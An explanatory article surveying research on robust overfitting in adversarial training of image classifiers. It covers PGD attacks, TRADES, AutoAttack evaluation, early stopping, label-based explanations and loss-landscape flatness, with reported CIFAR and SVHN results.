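# Robust overfitting in adversarial training: the energy explanation and the case for reweighting the loss

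## What is adversarial training, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. Someone can often make an ordinary neural network misclassify a photograph by changing each pixel by an amount too small to notice, so the method trains the network on images altered in this way. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, still rate it the most effective empirical defence. Late in training, however, the network often becomes less robust on new images while it keeps improving on its training images, which researchers call robust overfitting. Mirza and colleagues link this decline to a quantity called energy, and they propose a training method that gives some images more weight than others. To judge either idea, we need to know what the network minimises during training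 and how researchers measure its robustness afterwards.

### Logits, cross-entropy and adversarial examples

A classifier for K classes turns an image x into K numbers, z_1 to z_K, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class y:

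CE(x, y) = −log p_y(x) = −z_y + log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or the loss. Multiplying every logit by ten keeps the predicted class the same but pushes its probability towards one, which matters a good deal for attacks.

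An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is a valid image x* within distance ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class. Most work on robust overfitting measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. The usual bound is ε = 8/255, which allows every colour value to change at once by up to 8 in either direction on the 0 to 255 scale. Some papers write the bound as 0.031, which is nearly the same.

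### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's parameters and δ for the perturbation, it reads

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is an attack: for a fixed network, find the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training: adjust the parameters so that the loss stays low even on the attacked images.

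Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from a random point within the bound and repeats one step:

x_{t+1} = Π[ x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ CE(x_t, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of that gradient and moves each value in that direction by a fixed step size α. The projection Π then resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. For example, if a pixel value is 100 and ε = 8, the permitted range is 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts the value at 105, α = 2, and the gradient is positive at both of the first two steps. The first step moves the value to 107. The second would move it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. PGD moves all 3,072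 values of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image in the same step.

Mądry and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset using attacks of seven PGD steps of size 2, with ε = 8. After each attack, they updated the network by ordinary gradient descent on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the whole problem. Neural networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Every PGD step needs its own gradient, which adds computing time.

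Standard adversarial training (SAT) is this procedure, and its loss on one example is simply

L_SAT = CE(x*, y)

with x* the output of PGD. The natural image serves only as the centre of the search. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed an alternative called TRADES, which keeps the natural image in the loss:

L_TRADES = CE(x, y) + β · KL[ p(x) ‖ p(x*) ]

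KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p_k(x) · log[p_k(x) / p_k(x*)]. It is zero when the network makes identical predictions for both images and grows as the predictions become more different. The attack also differs, because in TRADES PGD searches for the x* that maximises this divergence and doesn't use the true label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at x, so the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

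The loss has two terms because an attacker can succeed in two ways. Either the classifier is wrong about the natural image (natural error), or it is right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, so a permitted change can carry it across (boundary error). Robust error is exactly the sum of the two. The cross-entropy term targets the natural error and the divergence term targets the boundary error, with β setting the balance. Zhang and colleagues, who write β as 1/λ, varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. At β = 0.1, the network classified 91.3% of natural test images correctly but only 26.5% of images under a 20-step attack. The figures were 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. Most of the gain in robustness came between β = 0.1 and β = 1, and the further increase to β = 5 lost more natural accuracy for each point of robustness gained.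 Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 or β = 6 in their main experiments.

### What an attack can and cannot establish

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack and bound. The figure depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of natural images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that moves every pixel value by the full ε. It fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An attack can miss adversarial examples that a better search would find, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

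Mądry and colleagues were fairly optimistic that PGD comes close to finding the true worst-case loss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture is reasonable for the networks they examined but does not hold for every defence.

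Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two main reasons why PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. One is the fixed step size. The loss tends to level off after a few iterations, and further steps of the same length add little, so an attack with many steps can still be weak. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When the network gives the true class a probability very close to one, the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero, and in computer arithmetic it can become exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A network can reach this state just by having large logits, without its decisions being any harder to change. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model of this kind that classified 81.3% of natural images correctly. Their improved version of PGD reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%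 when run on cross-entropy, but to 41.2% when run on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model looks more robust than it is because its gradients mislead the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and judged that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masked gradients. The paper also lists warning signs of masking. Perhaps the most useful is a black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs, doing better than a white-box attack, which has full access to the network and should therefore be stronger. Another is a one-step attack doing better than an iterative one. Popovic, Paudel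 and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every form of masking.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.

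- APGD-CE runs Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, and so repairs the step size but not the loss.
- APGD-DLR runs it on the difference of logits ratio. This is the gap between the true class's logit and its strongest rival's, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits cancels out of the ratio, so large logits can no longer hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which tries nine wrong classes in turn.
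- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, instead of the highest loss within a fixed bound. It still uses gradients, but it copes with some models that mask them.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, with a budget of 5,000 queries to the model.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in every case but one. For 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the TRADES model from 56.4% to 53.1%, whereas one other defence dropped from 66.9% to 26.9%. PGD is therefore a tolerable guide for plain adversarial training, where it was off by about three points, but it can be badly wrong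 for a method that alters the loss in some new way. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimal test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench gives the best known estimate of accuracy as well as an AutoAttack score for each of its more than 120 defences.

TRADES can also produce gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed. An ordinary run scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another run scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to about 12%, and a black-box attack beating a white-box one is a warning sign of masking. Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten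 times for each of several settings, and counted a run as masked when PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least eight percentage points. With their default batch size and learning rate, all ten runs at β = 1 met that criterion, as did seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Any method that scales down the divergence term for many images might have the same problem, and PGD results alone would not reveal it.

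### Datasets and checkpoints

Most of the results come from four collections of small labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, cropped from street views. Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, has 200 classes. Robust accuracies from different collections are not comparable. In Croce and Hein's tests, the leading CIFAR-10 models correctly classified more than half of the test images under AutoAttack, while the better of two CIFAR-100 models correctly classified 28.4%.

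During training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, usually after each epoch (one pass through the training images). Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, set the convention for reporting their results. The "best" figure is the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint, and the "final" figure is the average robust test error over the last five epochs. The best-to-last drop, which is robust accuracy at the best checkpoint minus robust accuracy at the end, directly measures robust overfitting. A method can raise robust accuracy at the best checkpoint without shrinking the drop, or shrink the drop while leaving the best accuracy unchanged or even lowering it.

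Rice and colleagues point out that picking the best checkpoint by its test score leaks information from the test set into the choice of model. A training run may produce a hundred or more checkpoints, and each one's measured accuracy is partly luck because the test set is a finite sample. The highest score therefore tends to be a lucky one. Setting aside some training images as a validation set avoids this problem, since the checkpoint can be chosen on those and the test images used only once, for the final measurement. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose. The checkpoint they chose on the validation set had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen on the test set itself. The difference was only 0.2 points, but the comparison covers one network and one training method, and avoiding the leak required only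 2% of the training images.

A weak attack can still overstate robustness on a validation set. Li and colleagues chose their checkpoints on validation data using ten-step PGD, and the masked runs looked robust until the final test with AutoAttack.

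## What happens to robust accuracy when training goes on too long?

In ordinary image classification, researchers usually train a network for as long as they can. Its error on new images tends to keep falling, even after it classifies every training image correctly. Rice and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for adversarial training. They called the problem robust overfitting and saw it on all four datasets they tried, with SAT, TRADES and one-step adversarial training.

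### One training run on CIFAR-10

Their repeat of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment gives the clearest example. They trained a Wide ResNet, 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width, for 200 epochs. The training attack was ten-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 and ε = 8/255. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's parameters, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150.

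Rice and colleagues report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Their run looked normal for the first 100 epochs. Robust test error fell to its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose as training continued, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs. Robust training error kept falling during the same period, and clean test error, the error on unaltered images, improved slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. Someone who monitored only the training loss and clean test error would have seen no reason to stop.

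By the end of such a run, the network does far better on training images than on test images. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) used the same training setup with a smaller network, ResNet-18. The final network had a robust error of about 18% on the training images and 51% on the test images.

The timing suggests that the learning rate plays a part, so Rice and colleagues replaced the sudden drop with four smoother schedules. Robust overfitting still occurred under all of them, and their best robust errors were all higher than with the sudden drop. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust error began to rise before any drop. They infer that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, which fits both cases. A short enough schedule can end before much overfitting occurs. In one-step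 adversarial training, 50 epochs with a learning rate that rose and then fell back to zero gave a final robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). But they had to choose the number of epochs carefully, because a shorter run underperformed and a longer one overfitted.

### Other datasets and bounds

Besides the ℓ∞ bound, Rice and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm, which measures a perturbation by the square root of the sum of its squared changes. They trained a ResNet-18 in most of these experiments and a larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the best-to-last drop in robust accuracy.

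| Dataset | Bound | Best robust error | Final robust error | Drop (points) | Clean error, best to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% to 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% to 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% to 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% to 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% to 45.9% |
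| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% to 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% to 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% to 63.2% |

The ImageNet drops are by far the largest, but they are the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues started from published robust models and continued training them at a low learning rate, without a full record of how the ℓ∞ model had been trained. That model's robust error varied widely from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five. Clean error also rose by 13 to 23 points, so these networks were getting worse at the task in general, whereas on SVHN and CIFAR-10 only robustness suffered. The paper also reports the ℓ2 bound for ImageNet inconsistently, as 76/255 in the results table, 128/255 in the text and 3 in the appendix. The ImageNet runs show that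 the effect isn't confined to small images, but the SVHN and CIFAR figures are a better guide to its usual size.

### Early stopping and the gains of later methods

The simplest response is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint and discarding the later ones. Rice and colleagues argued that this alone could match almost all the improvements over SAT reported for newer algorithms. Their direct comparison was with TRADES, which had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Using the same kind of network and the same 20-step attack, they obtained 42.3% from SAT with early stopping. Under their own, slightly stronger attack, robust error was 43.2% for SAT and 45.0% for TRADES.

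TRADES had also benefited from early stopping. Its public code reduced the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended training at epoch 76, which is about where robust error is lowest. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES for 200 epochs, robust error rose to 50.6%. They tested four combinations of network and schedule under the ℓ∞ bound, and robust accuracy clearly declined in three. The exception was a ResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule that the TRADES paper describes, probably because a small network on a short schedule has less opportunity to overfit.

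The published SAT and TRADES models have robust accuracies of 47.0% and 56.4% under PGD. Rice and colleagues' single SAT run covers almost the same range, with 56.8% at its best and 48.6% at the end, so much of the apparent advantage of TRADES may have come from when its training stopped. A new training method therefore needs an early-stopped baseline before anyone can credit it with a gain. The comparison covers one dataset and relies on PGD, not AutoAttack, so it doesn't show that TRADES is useless.

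Early stopping often lowers clean accuracy, which may still be improving when robust accuracy peaks. In the CIFAR-10 run above, clean accuracy was 0.5 points lower at the best checkpoint than at the end. The difference was 0.9 points for TRADES and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 with the ℓ∞ bound. Singla and colleagues found a larger difference, 2.1 points, with their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The checkpoint they chose on validation data had 81.6% clean accuracy and 51.1% robust accuracy, compared with 83.7% and 49.2% at the end. Which network is preferable depends on how often one expects an attack. In the ImageNet runs and on CIFAR-100 with the ℓ2 bound, clean accuracy had also fallen by the end, so there was no such trade-off.

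### Other remedies

Rice and colleagues also tested several standard treatments for overfitting, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties add a term to the loss that grows with the absolute values (ℓ1) or squares (ℓ2) of the network's weights. Cutout hides a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and each training batch contains equal numbers of these and the original images. The table shows each method at its best setting.

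| Remedy | Best robust error | Final robust error | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

The final figures for early stopping come from the checkpoint chosen using the validation set. No other method had a lower final robust error.

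The penalties were the least successful. Weak ones left the overfitting in place, and strong ones nearly closed the gap between training and test error only by making the network do badly on both. The final robust error for the ℓ2 penalty is uncertain, since the main table gives 55.2% and an appendix gives 51.4%. Only 55.2% agrees with the reported 8.8-point drop in robust accuracy. Both values are well above the error with early stopping.

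Cutout and mixup reduced the drop in robust accuracy to between two and three points. With cutout, robust error still rose steadily late in training, though more slowly when larger squares of the image were hidden. With mixup, robust error was noisy but tended to fall throughout training. The final mixup network was no more robust than one trained with cutout, and its clean error was much higher. Combining either method with early stopping gave about the same robust error as early stopping alone.

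Extra data was the only addition that clearly helped. Its best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, more than six points below the best from early stopping alone. The 6.9-point gap between that checkpoint and the final error of 47.1% is misleading, because the smoothed error curve was fairly flat. Even after the training error had settled, robust error varied by almost ten points between epochs, so the best checkpoint was partly lucky. The final figure has a standard deviation of more than four points.

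### Why larger networks do not escape it

Robust overfitting seems to contradict what double descent suggests about longer training. Classical statistics predicts that a model with too many parameters will overfit, but large neural networks often don't. In double descent, test error first falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again once the network is large enough to fit the training data. Longer training also lets a network fit its training data more closely, so one might expect it to help in the same way as a larger network.

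Rice and colleagues separated the effects of network width and training time by training Wide ResNets of different widths, each for the full schedule. They found double descent in width, with final robust test error starting its second fall at a width factor of about 5, although the network was still far from fitting all the attacked training images. But at every width, the final network was less robust than the best checkpoint from the same run. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so the wider network's error still rose by seven points after its best checkpoint. A larger network is therefore more robust at any given stage of training, but training it for too long still reduces its robustness, and double descent in width can't explain why.

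Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena, but a later result suggests that they may have something in common. Singla and colleagues replaced ReLU, the function that sets negative signals inside the network to zero, with a smoother function called SiLU. Double descent disappeared, so final robust error simply decreased as the networks became wider, and robust overfitting shrank too. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell by 7.1 points from the best checkpoint to the last with ReLU, but by only 1.5 points with SiLU. However, SiLU also made the training images harder to fit, which could have weakened the two effects separately.

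### How the decline depends on ε

The decline is smaller when the permitted perturbation, ε, is smaller. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε set to 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. At 2/255, robust test accuracy changed relatively little late in training, and the decline became more severe as ε grew. This is consistent with ordinary training, where ε is zero and test accuracy doesn't usually fall at all.

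The size of the allowed perturbation may also help explain why Rice and colleagues found smaller drops with the ℓ2 bound on SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Their ℓ2 bound of 128/255 allows a length of only about 0.5, so the network had to resist much smaller changes overall.

Above ε = 8/255, the trend appears to reverse. Wei and colleagues report that robust accuracy fell from 47.8% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last with ε = 8/255 (a drop of 5.3 points), from 38.7% to 34.1% with 12/255 (4.6 points), and from 31.3% to 28.1% with 16/255 (3.2 points). They take this as evidence that very large perturbations make overfitting milder. But in each case the network lost between 10% and 12% of its best accuracy, so the smaller drops might only mean that these networks had less robustness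 to lose. Comparisons of the drop across values of ε, or across datasets, therefore need to account for the best accuracy too.

### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Some researchers save time by training on one-step attacks such as FGSM instead of PGD. This can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks. It happens much faster than robust overfitting and shows different symptoms.

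Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, around epoch 20 in all three tracked runs. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a case of gradient masking, the network still resisted the one-step attack used in training, and its accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%.

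Robust overfitting is slower than catastrophic overfitting and doesn't depend on a weak training attack. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points over roughly 100 epochs, and the final network still classified almost half the test images correctly under attack. Their test for telling the two apart is to run a stronger attack on the training images. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails on these images too. After robust overfitting, it remains robust on them and loses robust accuracy only on images it hasn't seen, under the same attack used in training.

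Preventing catastrophic overfitting doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues' networks eventually collapsed when trained with an FGSM step size of 10/255. Reducing the step size to 7/255 avoided the collapse, but robust error still rose gradually, from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end of training.

### How large is the decline in recent work?

Plain adversarial training still shows the decline. Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the 5.3-point drop in a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs, using a public codebase that includes common refinements to the basic method. Their best checkpoint came at epoch 108, soon after the learning rate fell at epoch 100. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) likewise places the peak robust accuracy of standard adversarial training between epochs 100 and 120 of 200.

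Many recent papers report only one checkpoint, so their results don't show the size of the drop. Pan, for example, follows a benchmark that selects each network by its validation accuracy under PGD. This is a fair way to compare the best that each method can do, but a method that declines steeply after its peak can receive the same score as one that stays level.

Lee and Chung do report the drop, for five methods of adversarial distillation. In distillation, a network (the student) learns to match the predicted probabilities of another network that is already robust (the teacher), rather than learning only from the correct labels. They trained students on CIFAR-10 with each method and two teachers. With one teacher, the students lost between 5.1 and 8.0 points of robust accuracy after their peak. The average loss was 7.2 points, about as much as Rice and colleagues had found for SAT six years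 earlier. With the other teacher, the average loss was only 0.5 points, and no method lost more than 0.7. With a recent method, robust accuracy can therefore fall by almost nothing or by as much as it did with SAT, depending on the teacher. Choosing the more robust teacher does not necessarily prevent the decline. The teacher whose students declined most had a robust accuracy of 66.1% under AutoAttack, against 57.7% for the other, yet its students finished at 40.7% on average, while the weaker teacher's students finished at 50.6%.

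## Why does robust accuracy fall while the training loss improves?

A falling training loss shows only that the network fits its attacked training images more closely. If it does this by learning details that don't recur in other images, robust test accuracy can fall at the same time. Researchers disagree about why this happens in adversarial training but much less in ordinary training. Some blame the labels or the shortage of data, and others blame the features the network relies on, the shape of the loss around its weights, or the loss function itself. To show that one of these factors causes the decline, researchers would have to change that factor alone and find that the decline changes too. Few experiments so far have come close to doing this.

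### Labels that demand too much confidence

Cross-entropy normally uses one-hot labels, which give the true class a probability of one and every other class zero. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that these labels are a poor target for some attacked images. If a photograph of a cat lies close to the boundary with the dog class, an attack may make it look at least as much like a dog to the network, but the label still requires complete confidence in "cat". A label that is correct for the original image therefore becomes noisy once the attack has moved the image. On this account, the network learns the easier images first, and its robust test accuracy falls when it later memorises the hard ones.

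The hard images keep affecting training because their one-hot labels keep the gradient of the loss from reaching zero. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − t_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and t_k is the target probability. With a one-hot label, this is zero only when the network gives the true class a probability of one. If the target were 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the derivative would be zero once the network predicted those values, and the image would stop changing the weights.

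Networks can memorise attacked images. Dong and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a large Wide ResNet on them. TRADES reached almost 100% robust training accuracy, although there was no pattern to learn. SAT failed to converge because its gradients were unstable, but it succeeded once they added the loss on natural images early in training and gradually phased it out. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the gap between training and test accuracy widened steadily with the share of corrupted labels. Because they changed the labels directly, this is evidence of a causal effect and not just a correlation, but a random label is a much cruder error than an overconfident one.

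The evidence is less direct for true labels. Dong and colleagues found no robust overfitting when ε was small, which makes sense if a small perturbation can't move an image far from what its label describes. They also trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by adversarial loss. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means the networks agreed on which image was harder in more than 90% of pairs. An image's difficulty therefore comes from its content rather than from chance events in one training run. Neither finding proves that the labels cause the decline, since a smaller ε makes the whole task easier and an image can be hard for reasons unrelated to its label.

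### Do softer labels prevent the decline?

Dong and colleagues' remedy is temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each natural training image. At each epoch, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current prediction. The loss on the attacked image then has an extra term:

L = CE(x*, y) + w · ‖p(x*) − p̄(x)‖²

Here p̄(x) is the running average, rescaled to sum to one, and the weight w increases to 30 during training. If the network's predictions for an image have had low confidence for many epochs, the penalty discourages very confident predictions on the attacked version.

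They compared this with four other methods, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Label smoothing moves the same small amount of probability away from the true class for every image. Self-adaptive training softens each label using the network's own predictions. The third method combines distillation with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over many training steps. In co-teaching, two networks train together and each selects the examples the other learns from. All figures are robust accuracies.

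| Method | Best, PGD | Final, PGD | Drop | Best, AutoAttack | Final, AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 52.6% | 44.9% | 7.7 | 47.7% | 41.8% | 5.9 |
| Label smoothing | 53.7% | 48.9% | 4.8 | 49.0% | 44.4% | 4.6 |
| Self-adaptive training | 53.8% | 53.3% | 0.5 | 50.2% | 49.7% | 0.5 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 54.9% | 53.8% | 1.1 | 50.4% | 49.8% | 0.6 |
| Co-teaching | 51.3% | 50.5% | 0.8 | 49.6% | 48.5% | 1.1 |
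| Temporal ensembling | 55.8% | 54.8% | 1.0 | 50.6% | 49.6% | 1.0 |

Dong and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, so the "best" figures are slightly too high, but the drop still differs greatly between methods. Label smoothing left most of it in place, while the methods that adjust the target separately for each image reduced it to about one point. This supports the idea that particular images, rather than general overconfidence, are the problem. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the methods also differ in other ways. Temporal ensembling, for instance, also ties the prediction for the attacked image to predictions for the natural one, much as TRADES does.

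Most of the improvement remains under AutoAttack. At the end of training, temporal ensembling was 9.9 points ahead of SAT under PGD and 7.8 points ahead under AutoAttack. Temporal ensembling was the best method under PGD, but self-adaptive training and the distillation method finished very slightly higher under AutoAttack. All the methods also had a higher best accuracy than SAT under AutoAttack, so they provide a benefit that early stopping cannot. Temporal ensembling had an even larger effect on SVHN, where its AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.8 points, compared with 8.4 for SAT.

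Co-teaching handles noisy labels differently, by leaving out the suspect examples. It stopped most of the decline in robust accuracy, but its final robust accuracy was lower than that of the other methods that did so. Dong and colleagues attribute this gap to the loss of training data.

### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung altered the share of hard images directly. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of the same architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds for each. They called a training image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it at the epoch when their robust accuracy was highest. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 5,217 qualified with a ResNet-18, 8,979 with MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, and 1,559 with a Wide ResNet with 34 layers. Most of the images that the smaller networks fail on can't simply be damaged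 or mislabelled, since a larger network can learn them.

Lee and Chung then built training sets from images that all the networks could learn and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As that share increased, the gap between robust training and test accuracy under SAT widened, and test performance worsened. The replacement also removed useful images, which might have lowered test accuracy by itself. But when a student learned from a teacher that was uncertain about the unlearnable images, its robust test accuracy remained stable on the same training sets, even at 20%. When the teacher was confident about them, the student's accuracy fell as it did under SAT. Unlearnable images therefore don't have to cause a decline, and the damage seems to require confident targets as well.

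These are the two teachers from the previous section whose students declined by such different amounts. Lee and Chung measured the teachers' uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a completely confident prediction and about 2.3 when ten classes are equally likely. On the unlearnable images, entropy averaged 0.06 for the teacher whose students declined and 1.88 for the other. The teachers are different networks with different training histories, so entropy may not be the only difference that matters. In another experiment, Lee and Chung ruled out network design as an explanation by taking a teacher from an earlier or later stage of adversarial training and using it to train a new network of the same design. The early teacher, which generalised well, reduced the student's overfitting, and the late, overfitted one made it worse.

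Lee and Chung also offer a theory based on a two-layer network and artificial data. Each image contains random noise and one of two useful features, but the network can represent only one of these features. It learns that feature early, and the images containing it then produce very little gradient. The other images still produce gradients, and the network can reduce their loss only by memorising their noise. An attacker can then use the memorised noise to fool the network on new images. They prove that robust test error approaches zero if every training image is learnable, but stays at about one half or higher if a few are not. This would explain why robust accuracy falls late in training, after the network has learned the easy images.

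The proof assumes that the training attack can alter only the part of the image that contains the useful feature, while the test attack can alter all of it. The network in the proof therefore never trains against the perturbations that defeat it. On real images, robust accuracy falls under the same attack used in training, so the theory leaves part of robust overfitting unexplained.

### Does the network settle in a sharp minimum?

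Another explanation concerns how sensitive the loss is to the network's weights. Small changes to the weights barely affect the loss in a flat region but raise it quickly in a sharp one. The training and test sets give slightly different losses for the same weights, so a solution with a low training loss only within a very narrow region may perform poorly on new images.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) tests this by moving the weights w a distance α in a random direction d and measuring the adversarial loss at w + αd. Each altered network needs new adversarial images. Earlier studies had reused images made for the original network, which underestimated the loss and hid any relationship with robustness. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the loss around the weights was flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. It became sharper as training continued,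 while the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images.

A sharpness measure can be misleading if it depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, you can multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any prediction, but a fixed change to the weights will then have a different effect. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, designed measures that such rescaling doesn't affect. They also found that flatness decreased considerably during overfitting and that the more robust variants of adversarial training had flatter minima. Dong and colleagues compared four indicators across networks trained on true and random labels, and only flatness with respect to the weights was a fairly reliable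 guide to the robust generalisation gap.

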